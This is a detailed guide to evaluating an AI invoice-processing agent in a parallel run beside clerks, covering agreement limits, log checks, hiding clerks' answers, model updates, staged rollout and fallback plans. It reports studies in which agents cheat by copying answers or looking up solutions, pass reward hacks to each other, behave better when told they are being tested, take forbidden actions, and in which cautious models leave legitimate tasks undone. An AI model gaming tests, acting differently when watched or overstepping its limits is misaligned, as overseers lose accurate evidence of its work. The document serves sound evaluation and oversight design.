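The company should then count how often pairs of runs agree, because the share of cases on which every run agrees depends on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree only 43% of the time. Any two runs agree 82% of the time, however many runs there are.

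If the agent will process each invoice once in service, the company should judge its accuracy on the first run alone. An agent that is right 90% of the time has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in three independent attempts, so scoring the best of three would overstate its accuracy in service.

Running an agent more than once on the same task can also be useful once it is in service. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, ran 48 set-ups ten times each on one data analysis task, found considerable variation, and recommended repeated runs as standard practice. A company might run its doubtful invoices three times and send those with conflicting answers to a clerk. This triples the computing cost for those invoices, and it won't catch a mistake that the agent makes every time.

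### Setting the expected match rate

Staff disagree with one another too. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), financial analysts with about ten years' experience graded research reports, and pairs of them agreed on 81% of items on average. The three experts who graded financial models in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) agreed with each other on 89.4% of cases. Grading is different work from processing invoices, so the company should measure how often its own staff agree by giving the same 300 cases to two clerks who can't see each other's answers.

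The two measurements limit how often the agent and a clerk can match. For a given case, let *pᵢ* be the chance that the agent gives answer *i*, and *qᵢ* the chance that a randomly chosen clerk does. The agent and the clerk match with probability Σ*pᵢqᵢ*. Two runs of the agent match with probability Σ*pᵢ*², and two clerks with probability Σ*qᵢ*². If *A* is the agent's average agreement with itself and *S* is the clerks' average agreement with each other, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

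match rate ≤ √(*A* × *S*)

Suppose *A* is 90% and *S* is 80%. The highest possible match rate is then about 85%, apart from chance variation in the sample. Even a perfectly consistent agent could not exceed 89%, so a company that demands 95% is asking for the impossible. A match rate of about 80% would mean that the agent differs from a clerk about as often as another clerk does. A rate of 93% should worry the company, because the agent has most likely seen the clerks' answers.

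The company should calculate this limit separately for each part of the result. Two clerks will almost always read the same total from an invoice, so an agent that matches them on only 85% of totals is making mistakes. They may agree much less often about whether to query a charge. The same pattern appears in *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth*, where an AI grader matched the experts on 91.2% of the more mechanical items but only 82.9% of the items about valuation.

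Even when the match rate is at the expected level, the agent may consistently make the same mistake as the clerks. Staff therefore need to work out the correct answer for a random sample of the matching cases, as in a payroll test.

### Comparing the final record before the steps

Two clerks can process an invoice correctly in different ways. One looks up the purchase order first and the other starts with the supplier's account, but both record £1,240 for the same supplier, in the same ledger account, on the same date. Comparing every step would turn up many harmless differences. Agents vary far more in their steps than in their decisions. In *DFAH-Bench*, decisions agreed 94–95% of the time, but the full sequence of tools, inputs and results agreed only 45–52% of the time.

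A sensible starting point is the final record (payee, amount, ledger account and date). The comparison should also include anything else the agent changed or sent outside its own notes, such as an email to a supplier or a request for a manager's approval. *Replayable Financial Agents* describes an agent that quarantined a record with a negative trade price in all three runs but, according to the log, called the tool for alerting a person in only one. Comparing only the decisions would have missed this difference.

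Where the final records differ, staff can then look at the steps to find out why. In one case in *DFAH-Bench*, an agent used the same four tools in the same order in all three runs. In two runs, its search found a note on 50 similar cases, but in the other it worded the search differently and found no history. All three runs ended by passing the case to a person, so the difference did no harm, but a search that misses relevant history could change the result in another case.

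A few steps need checking even when the final records match. If a supplier sends new bank details, the company may require someone to confirm them by calling a phone number already on file. An agent that skips this call will still produce the right record for every honest supplier. The company may receive 1,000 genuine changes before a criminal sends a false one, so a test that compares only final records could easily miss the fault. Compulsory checks should therefore have their own pass mark.

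The company can verify these checks only if the log is complete. In September 2026 Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from the records of 48 completed runs. The runs still appeared to agree perfectly, because the same step was missing from every record. A separate record, made as each tool finished its work, revealed all 48 omissions. A company should therefore compare the agent's log with the logs kept by the ledger and email systems.

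The company also has to organise its logs well enough to reconstruct a decision later. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a study of agents that develop investment strategies, tested this on 44 run records. It reconstructed all 44 decisions when the files were arranged by stage and linked together, but none when the same files were unorganised or when only the final outputs were available.

### Hiding the incumbent's answer

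When an agent is tested on last March's invoices, the clerks' entries for those invoices may already be in the ledger it searches. If it copies them, the company learns only that the agent can find an old entry. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test task using information it wouldn't have in the real setting.

Copying can badly distort the result. Suppose an agent working alone would match the clerks on 850 of 1,000 invoices. If it finds and copies the clerks' answers to 100 of the other 150, the test will show a match rate of 95%. After cutover, there will be no clerks' answers to copy, and the agent will return to the 85% level it reaches alone.

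Agents differ greatly in how often they take such shortcuts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The tests used 25 scenarios with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. These rates are a good reason to check whether an agent copies a clerk's entries, though they don't predict how often it will.

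Telling an agent not to look up the answers does not reliably stop it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without a warning, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. Instructions against cheating reduced the overall rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest wording, and four cheated more after a warning.

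Reading the logs afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem either. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the resulting rates as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. Making the answers impossible for the agent to reach is safer.

The agent should see only what a clerk could have seen when the invoice arrived. For a replay, the company restores a copy of the ledger from that morning and removes later emails, payment confirmations and supplier statements. In a live parallel run, it gives the agent its own copy of the ledger and keeps the clerks' new entries out of it. Invoices from earlier months should stay visible, because a clerk would look at how a colleague coded the last bill from the same supplier.

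The company can test whether the barrier works. In a few trial cases, staff put a false answer where the real one used to be, with a total that is £1.37 too high. If the agent's entry is also £1.37 too high, it has copied the false answer.

Agents that share notes can learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. If an agent copies a clerk's entry and describes how in the shared notes, staff should reject the result and delete the description.

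### Agents that behave differently in a test

An agent may also work more carefully when it sees signs that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added sentence said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This is early evidence from a single task, and peralice called the work very tentative.

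Anthropic's own checks suggest that the issue is wider. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewing system judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, including whether it became better or worse and by how much.

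A parallel run has an advantage over most laboratory tests because its invoices are real. A company can easily lose this advantage by adding a supplier called "Test Ltd", or by telling the agent that payments are switched off. The agent should have the same instructions and tools as it will in service. Engineers can block payments at the connection to the bank, where the agent can't see the block.

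The company can also measure directly whether telling the agent it is being tested changes its performance. It takes 400 similar cases and adds a sentence to a random half saying that the case is part of a test. If the agent makes noticeably fewer errors on that half, its results in openly labelled tests are too favourable. If the agent works out for itself that both halves are tests, neither half shows how it would handle real work, so staff should keep checking a random sample of its work after cutover.

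### Whose books the agent should use each month

In accounting, one month's mistakes become part of the next month's starting point. In 2025 the AI research group Penrose Labs built a test of this, AccountingBench. Models had to close the books of a real software company using a year of its financial data, and the researchers compared the results with a human accountant's. GMA CPA, an accounting firm, described the results as mixed and noted that small errors can compound. *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, in the trade publication Public Accountant, presented the test as evidence that popular language models couldn't do accounting accurately. The test covered one company and models that are now more than a year old, so its design is more useful today than its scores.

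Later results are better documented, but they don't show whether errors build up. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 77.3%, the highest of 19 models, on 101 accounting tasks published by the software company DualEntry (Bacudo, *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high*, 2026). In a later round, no model exceeded 85% (DualEntry, *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting*, 2026). The tasks include bank reconciliation and month-end close, but they are separate, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next.

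A company testing an agent over several months must either reset the agent to the incumbent's books at the start of each month or let it continue from its own. Resetting makes errors easier to trace, because any difference in June must come from June's work, but it hides whether the agent finds and corrects its earlier mistakes.

Suppose the agent makes £1,000 of new errors each month and corrects a share *c* of those left from earlier months. After *n* months, the remaining errors total £1,000 × (1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ)/*c*, or £1,000 × *n* if it corrects none.

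| Share of old errors corrected each month | Errors each month with resets | Errors after 12 months without resets |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1,000 | £12,000 |
| 10% | £1,000 | About £7,200 |
| 50% | £1,000 | About £2,000 |

The three agents look identical with monthly resets, but after a year without resets, one agent's books contain six times as much error as another's. A company should therefore replay a past year twice, first with monthly resets to find and correct faults, then with the agent using its own books throughout. The second replay is closer to real service because the incumbent's books won't exist after cutover.

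If the agent continues from its own books, they may not match outside records, which reflect what the incumbent did. Suppose the clerk makes a £3,000 payment in May that the agent withholds. June's bank statement will show a payment that the agent never sent. Staff should give the agent the real statement, tell it that someone else made the payment, and count the difference once, in May.

Staff should also calculate the closing balances from the agent's ledger entries instead of relying on the totals it reports. PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation* summarises a test called FinBalance, in which the reported totals often differed significantly from the balances calculated from the entries.

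### When the model changes during the test

The language model inside an agent can become outdated before a parallel run ends. Google released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The cheaper models that a company might choose for routine work also change quickly. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Fortune, 2026) implies a gap of about five weeks between releases, and *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (Axios, 2026) reported one gap of only three weeks. A three-month test could easily span two new versions.

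Even models from the same family can behave very differently. Gray Swan dates Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon only six days apart, but Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon.

| Response to a new version | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the old version | All the evidence concerns one model | The provider may change something else or withdraw the model |
| Restart the test | The new version gets a full test | The test may never finish if versions arrive faster than it can run |
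| Replay recorded cases | Staff learn within days what has changed | Recorded cases can't reproduce every live condition |

Freezing the model version is the best choice during the test, if the provider will keep that version available until well after cutover. But the same model name doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) describes how users complained in July that Claude Fable 5 had got worse. Outside testers found that the model had not changed, but a filter was sending the hardest tasks to an older model. To catch such changes, the company can run the same 100 cases every week and look for a shift in the results.

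When the company has to change versions, replaying recorded cases is a reasonable first step, but it also needs to measure how much the agent's results vary when the version stays the same. Suppose it has 3,000 recorded invoices. It runs the old version on them again, and 150 results differ from the first run. It then runs the new version, and 240 results differ from that first run. The change of version therefore explains only about 90 of the 240 differences. Staff still need to review all 240, because they can't tell which ones the new version caused, and some may be improvements.

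The replay also needs a way to answer requests that the old version never made. If the old version looked up one supplier record and the new version looks up two, a recording of the old replies won't contain the second. Restoring the whole ledger as it stood on the day of the original run solves this for internal records, but not for a supplier's reply to an email the old version never sent.

If the replay shows no critical errors and no rise in ordinary ones, a short live run of the new version should be enough to check its speed and outside connections. A restart is justified if the replay reveals a new kind of serious error, or if the new version comes with different tools or instructions. The company will face the same choice after cutover, so it should keep the recorded cases and the people who know how to judge the results.

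### What a trial would need to report

All the studies of financial AI agents described here are benchmarks or experiments. None reports how long a firm ran an agent beside its staff or older software on live work, how often their results matched, and whether the firm then switched to the agent. The randomised test of automated underwriting at an American car-loan company came closer, but it began in 2013 and used lending software, not an agent.

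Benchmarks can still show where an agent might save time or create work. *FrontierFinance* (2026) gave human experts and two agents the same financial modelling tasks. The experts scored 77.2% on average, GPT-5.4 scored 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61.8%. The experts took 18.3 hours per task, and each agent took less than an hour. However, graders judged that six of Opus 4.6's financial models would need rebuilding from scratch, compared with two of GPT-5.4's and one of the experts'. Newer AI models have since replaced the ones both agents used, so the gap in quality may now be smaller. The comparison also leaves out the time a firm would spend checking the agents' work.

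A vendor may offer a trial at another company as evidence, perhaps claiming that its agent matched staff on 98% of invoices. A buyer should ask how many invoices and months the trial covered, which model version it used, and whether the agent could see the staff's entries. It should also ask how often two members of staff agreed on the same invoices. If they agreed on only 90%, a 98% match rate is above the limit of about 95%, and the vendor should explain why.

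## A worked plan for an invoice agent

Suppose a wholesaler wants an AI agent to approve and pay its supplier invoices. The wholesaler and its results are invented, but published figures help keep them realistic. The wholesaler receives 4,000 invoices a month from 400 suppliers, and six clerks process them. Amazon Business' *Spend management* quotes benchmarks of about 6,000 invoices a year per full-time employee where most work is manual, and 23,000 where software does much of it. At those rates, 48,000 invoices a year would need between two and eight people.

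*BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a pilot that three payment companies announced in October 2026, in which agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' websites. The wholesaler's agent would also decide which invoices to approve.

### Setting the limit

The wholesaler counts three kinds of error as critical: paying the wrong account, paying an invoice twice, and paying an amount wrong by more than £1,000. A wrong cost code, which charges the right payment to the wrong department, is a minor error. The limit is one critical error in 1,000 invoices, which would still allow 48 a year across 48,000 invoices.

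Published error rates vary too much to show whether clerks would meet this limit. APQC's *Percentage of total annual number of disbursements processed* gives a median of 1.5% of payments duplicated or otherwise wrong across 1,686 companies. That would be 720 a year for the wholesaler, though many would be too small to count as critical. In *Continuous Monitoring* (Ali, 2026), the city auditor of Richmond, Virginia, found a far lower rate, with 50 confirmed duplicate payments among 237,261 invoices over two years, or about one in 4,700. The true number may be higher, because the auditors followed up only 204 of the 5,249 invoices that matched their search.

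An error rate also doesn't reflect the size of each error. One Richmond bank transfer of $5.09 million, sent twice, made up 88% of the duplicated money. The wholesaler therefore requires a person to release every payment above £10,000, however well the agent performs. At the limit of four critical errors a month, the wholesaler could then lose at most about £40,000 a month on unreviewed payments, before any recovery.

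The agent also can't create suppliers or change their bank details. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent with access to email, purchasing, accounting and payments can combine under one identity financial controls that were kept separate for decades. ICAEW, the accountancy body, points out that criminals sometimes pose as suppliers and ask for a change of account details. If one agent could read such a request, change the account and send the money, nobody would have a chance to stop the fraud.

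### Why the parallel run lasts three months

By the rule of three, the wholesaler needs about 3,000 invoices without a critical error, which is roughly three weeks' work. But three weeks may not include a quarter-end, when suppliers send corrections and rebates and the accounts staff chase missing bills. So the wholesaler plans a three-month parallel run with 12,000 invoices. The run starts on 1 February, so it includes the quarter-end on 31 March and a further month for disputes to emerge.

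If errors on different invoices were independent, the agent could make up to six critical errors in 12,000 invoices and the wholesaler could still conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below one in 1,000. But each supplier sends about 30 invoices in three months, and an agent that misreads one may misread them all. If the correlation between errors on the same supplier's invoices is 0.1, the 12,000 invoices provide only as much information as about 3,080 independent ones, and the wholesaler can reach the same conclusion only if the agent makes no critical errors.

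| Length of run | Invoices | Equivalent independent invoices | Upper bound if there are no critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4,000 | 2,110 | 1 in 700 |
| 2 months | 8,000 | 2,760 | 1 in 920 |
| 3 months | 12,000 | 3,080 | 1 in 1,030 |
| 12 months | 48,000 | 3,720 | 1 in 1,240 |

Three months is therefore the shortest test, in whole months, that meets the limit. Running for longer adds little, because the same 400 suppliers keep sending invoices. At this correlation, the equivalent number can't exceed 4,000, but a test that allows one error needs about 4,750. So if the agent makes a critical error, extending the test can't make up for it, and the wholesaler has to correct the cause and start a new count.

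This adjustment is approximate because the correlation of 0.1 is a guess and the calculation assumes that every supplier sends the same number of invoices. If 40 suppliers sent half the invoices, the 12,000 would provide only as much evidence as about 1,300 independent ones, and the bound would be one in 430. In that case, the wholesaler should treat the result as weaker evidence and keep more human checks.

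Agents' errors cluster in practice. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested six models on business tasks after removing the records needed to show whether an action was allowed. The agents took the action anyway in 100 runs, and 61 of those runs came from four of the 27 tasks.

A good agent could easily fail this test. An agent with a true rate of one critical error in 10,000 invoices would make 1.2 in 12,000 on average, so the wholesaler should plan for at least one restart. It also shouldn't assume that its agent is that good. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in July on 160 accounting tasks, with eight attempts at each task. The best model met 56.4% of the graders' criteria, and no model got more than 2.6% of the tasks fully right in all eight attempts. Those tasks needed seven or eight files each, so they were harder than most invoices, and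 AI companies have since released stronger models.

### Reconciling a month of invoices

Before the live run, the wholesaler runs the agent on November's 4,000 invoices, with the clerks' entries hidden from it. The agent's final records match the clerks' on 3,560 invoices and differ on 440. For each difference, a senior accountant sees both answers without knowing which is the agent's, and works out the right one from the contract, the purchase order and the delivery note.

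| Finding | Invoices | What the wholesaler does |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers were acceptable | 180 | Nothing, or chooses one rule for the future |
| The agent made a minor error | 128 | Improves its instructions |
| A clerk made a minor error | 74 | Corrects the ledger |
| The agent's instructions were out of date | 35 | Updates them and looks for other old rules |
| The two answers put the payment in different months | 15 | Checks December for the opposite difference |
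| A clerk made a critical error | 5 | Recovers the money |
| The agent made a critical error | 3 | Corrects the cause before the live run |

Reviewing the 440 differences at ten minutes each takes 73 hours. This review is the main extra cost of the parallel run, since the wholesaler would be paying its clerks anyway.

The clerks' five critical errors are two duplicate payments, two payments under cancelled contracts and one bill at an old price. These common types of error account for 18%, 14% and 13% of the losses, respectively, in an analysis of more than 400 million invoices, according to IT Brief Australia's *Apexanalytix report says overpayments start beyond AP* (2026).

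In all three of its critical errors, the agent tried to pay a credit note instead of deducting it, because one supplier's credit notes look like its invoices. The same fault could have produced 30 errors if the supplier had sent more credit notes.

An agent can also make a mistake by following an outdated procedure exactly. In an example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent's written procedure omitted a purchasing review for a $45,000 invoice, although the company's current policy required one above $25,000. The supplier's record also listed the review as necessary, but the procedure had no step for checking that record. The wholesaler should correct such a procedure even if its clerks know the new rule and never read the document.

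The team also checks the 3,560 matching invoices. It compares every payment with the suppliers' monthly statements and searches for pairs with the same supplier, amount and date, because a random sample of a few hundred is too small to find errors as rare as one in 1,000. The search finds one duplicate, which both the clerk and the agent paid because the supplier had two records in the ledger. *City Accounts Payable Audit* (Jacksonville Council Auditor's Office, 2025) found duplicate supplier accounts and more than $3.8 million in duplicate payments, which the city later corrected.

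That makes six critical errors for the clerks and four for the agent, so the clerks would exceed the limit set for the agent. This doesn't justify relaxing the limit, because the agent could repeat a mistake across hundreds of invoices overnight. But the clerks' errors will continue while the agent is delayed, so the wholesaler should add the new duplicate search to their work immediately.

After correcting the instructions, the team reruns the agent five times on each invoice it got wrong. An error that occurs half the time has a 50% chance of not appearing in a single rerun, but only a 3% chance of not appearing in any of the five. The team then replays December's invoices, which it did not use to make the corrections.

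Improvements on familiar cases may not carry over to new ones. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models to build and improve agents for seven business tasks, including reviewing supplier invoices. Claude Opus 4.8's agents improved by an average of 16.9 points on the tests it wrote for itself, but by 3.2 on tests it had not seen.

The team also invents 50 invoices with missing documents, such as a bill with no record of who ordered the goods. In DeputyBench, agents took a forbidden action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed the action was forbidden and in 10.3% when the relevant records were missing. The gap was much smaller outside the four worst tasks, so the wholesaler's agent may not share this weakness, but checking with 50 invented invoices takes little work.

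### A model update in week seven

The live run begins on 1 February, and the agent makes no critical errors in its first six weeks. In week seven, the vendor withdraws the agent's language model, which the wholesaler had frozen for the test, and supplies a new version.

The team replays the roughly 5,500 invoices recorded since 1 February through the new version, using copies of the ledger from each day. The new version makes no critical errors and slightly fewer minor ones than the old version. But it passes 19% of invoices to a person, compared with 12% for the old version. At 4,000 invoices a month, the clerks would have 280 more to handle.

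Caution of this kind is common among the safest models. In DeputyBench, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol avoided forbidden actions in 99.1% of runs, but they left 15.8% and 11.6% of legitimate tasks undone. The wholesaler accepts 19% because some invoices need a person under any system. Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2026) reports that, on average, 18.4% of invoices have a problem that needs attention.

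To test the new version on live work, the team extends the parallel run by a month, to 31 May. By then, the new version will have processed about 10,500 live invoices, including those from the quarter-end. Adjusted for repeated suppliers, these provide as much evidence as about 2,980 independent invoices. If none has a critical error, the upper bound on the critical error rate is almost exactly one in 1,000 from live work alone, and the replay provides some extra assurance.

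### Letting the agent decide 10% of invoices

The parallel run can't test what happens after the agent acts. The agent's emails never reached a supplier, so nobody knows whether its queries recover money or merely delay payment and annoy people. On 1 June, the wholesaler therefore begins a live split in which the agent makes the decisions on about 10% of invoices.

The plan assigns suppliers rather than individual invoices, giving the agent 40 of the 400 suppliers, chosen at random from small, medium and large ones. If it assigned each invoice separately and a supplier sent the same bill twice, a clerk might pay one copy and the agent the other.

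The parallel run continues for the other 360 suppliers, with the agent silently processing their invoices and staff comparing its results with the clerks'. This costs little. For the agent's own 40 suppliers, a clerk also processes a random quarter of the invoices without seeing the agent's answers. The live split shows the wholesaler how suppliers respond to the agent, and the parallel run shows how often it makes mistakes.

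The live split alone is too small to measure the rate of critical errors. In three months, the agent will decide about 1,200 invoices from 40 suppliers. Because errors on invoices from the same supplier tend to be related, these provide only about as much information as 310 independent invoices. Even if the agent made no critical errors, we could conclude only that its critical error rate was probably below one in 100.

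Human reviewers check the invoice and the supplier's record before releasing any of the agent's payments above £10,000. If they stop a critical error, the wholesaler still counts it against the agent, because otherwise the agent's error count would depend on how alert the reviewers were. The wholesaler can test the reviewers by planting a few wrong payments each month and blocking them at the bank connection.

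### When to widen the agent's share

Forrester, a research firm, advises finance departments to expand an agent's autonomy only as trust builds. Trust is too vague to act on, so before June the wholesaler writes down what would justify giving the agent a larger share of the work and what would justify returning it to the clerks.

| Measure | To widen the agent's share | To return all decisions to the clerks |
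|---|---|---|
| Critical errors | None among its own invoices for a quarter, and a tested correction for any in its silent work | Too many in a quarter (see the next table) |
| Supplier bank details | Staff have confirmed every change by phone | One payment to an unconfirmed account |
| Minor errors | No more frequent than the clerks' | Twice the clerks' rate for a month |
| Invoices passed to staff | Below 20% | More than staff can clear before payment is due |
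| Records | The agent's log agrees with the ledger and email logs | A missing or altered entry that nobody can explain |

If the results are good, the agent's share rises to 40% on 1 September. It stays there through the year-end close in January, and cutover follows on 1 February, a year after the live run began. The wholesaler could move faster, but the agent would then be handling every invoice during its first year-end close.

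After a single critical error, the wholesaler stops the agent from deciding that type of invoice until someone has found and corrected the cause. The wholesaler takes back all the work only after several errors, and that number has to rise with the agent's share of invoices, because even a good agent will make more mistakes when it handles more of them.

| Agent's share | Invoices per quarter | Critical errors that trigger a return | Chance of a return if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance if it is 1 in 1,000 |
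|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,200 | 2 | 0.7% | 34% |
| 40% | 4,800 | 3 | 1.3% | 86% |
| 100% | 12,000 | 5 | 0.8% | 99% |

If the wholesaler kept the trigger at two errors after cutover, a good agent would have about a 34% chance of a return each quarter. These figures assume that errors are independent. If errors are related, one supplier's confusing invoices could trigger a return on their own. An unnecessary return is acceptable while the clerks are still there, because it takes only a few weeks of their time.

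The triggers work only if staff look for errors, because suppliers often don't report being paid twice. Of Richmond's 50 duplicates, 27 went unnoticed until the auditor's review. Scottish public bodies compare their payment records every two years, and Audit Scotland's *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (2026) counts 260 duplicates in the latest round. Of these, 37 came from the previous round, because some organisations reviewed their results late. The wholesaler therefore runs its duplicate search every week and follows up each result within five working days.

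### Keeping people who can take the work back

To take the work back safely after the agent is switched off, the clerks need a list of its open queries, unpaid invoices, scheduled payments and promises to suppliers. Cancelled payments also have to stay cancelled. Richmond's finance staff voided three duplicate payments, but the payment system sent them again the same day because it couldn't cancel invoices whose purchase orders were closed.

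The wholesaler rehearses a return to manual processing once a quarter. Staff switch off the agent without notice, and the clerks process a full day's invoices, about 190, using only the handover list. They also cancel one small payment and check the next day that it has not gone out.

All six clerks stay until the agent has handled every invoice for a full quarter, at the end of April. The wholesaler then keeps three of them for at least another year, to cover the first year-end under the agent and the audit that follows. These three handle the invoices the agent passes on, release large payments and check the agent's results. They also process a random 5% of invoices from scratch each month, because people who only review someone else's answers gradually lose the skill of working them out.

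Three clerks can process about 2,000 invoices a month, half of what arrives. After a return to manual processing, an invoice that arrived in the third week would wait about three weeks for a clerk. Processing takes another 8.2 days on average, according to Ardent Partners, so the wholesaler would start to miss 30-day payment deadlines with invoices from about that week. It therefore needs three more trained people who can start within three weeks, such as former clerks now in other departments. If it can't name them, it should keep more than three clerks.

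### How the plan changes for a lending agent

A lender can use the first part of this plan almost unchanged. Staff can check within days whether an agent has read each payslip, calculated income and applied the lending rules correctly. But the lender must wait 12 months to learn whether the agent chose the right borrowers.

Suppose the lender receives 4,000 applications a month and, after independent validation, gives the agent 10% of them. Both the agent and the human underwriters assess every application, so the lender can compare the loans on which they disagree. If the agent would approve, and the underwriters decline, 8% of applications, the agent's 400 applications will produce 32 such loans a month. With the default rates in the earlier lending example, the lender needs about 330 of these loans, which will take ten months to collect and another 12 to produce outcomes. The agent's share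 should therefore stay at 10% for most of two years, whereas the invoice agent's rises after three months.

The vendor will probably replace the language model several times in those 22 months. By the time the lender knows how the loans turned out, the agent that chose them may no longer exist. It is safer to have the agent collect and check the facts, and to have a separate credit model, which the lender can freeze, estimate the risk. The lender then doesn't have to restart the 12-month wait for the credit model whenever the agent changes. It still has to run old documents through the new agent to confirm that the income figures stay the same, because they affect the score.

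The triggers for return also have to rely on early signs, such as missed first payments, misread incomes and unexpected changes in approval rates. Even a quick return can't undo loans the agent has already made. If it approves 240 loans a month averaging £5,000, the lender will have lent £14.4 million on the agent's decisions before the first loans are 12 months old. The lender should therefore limit the size of each loan and the total amount the agent can lend.

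Underwriters have to stay on staff longer than invoice clerks for the same reason. If the lender widens the agent's share after 22 months, the first loans made after that change won't have 12-month outcomes until month 34. Until then, the lender needs enough experienced underwriters to take back every application.
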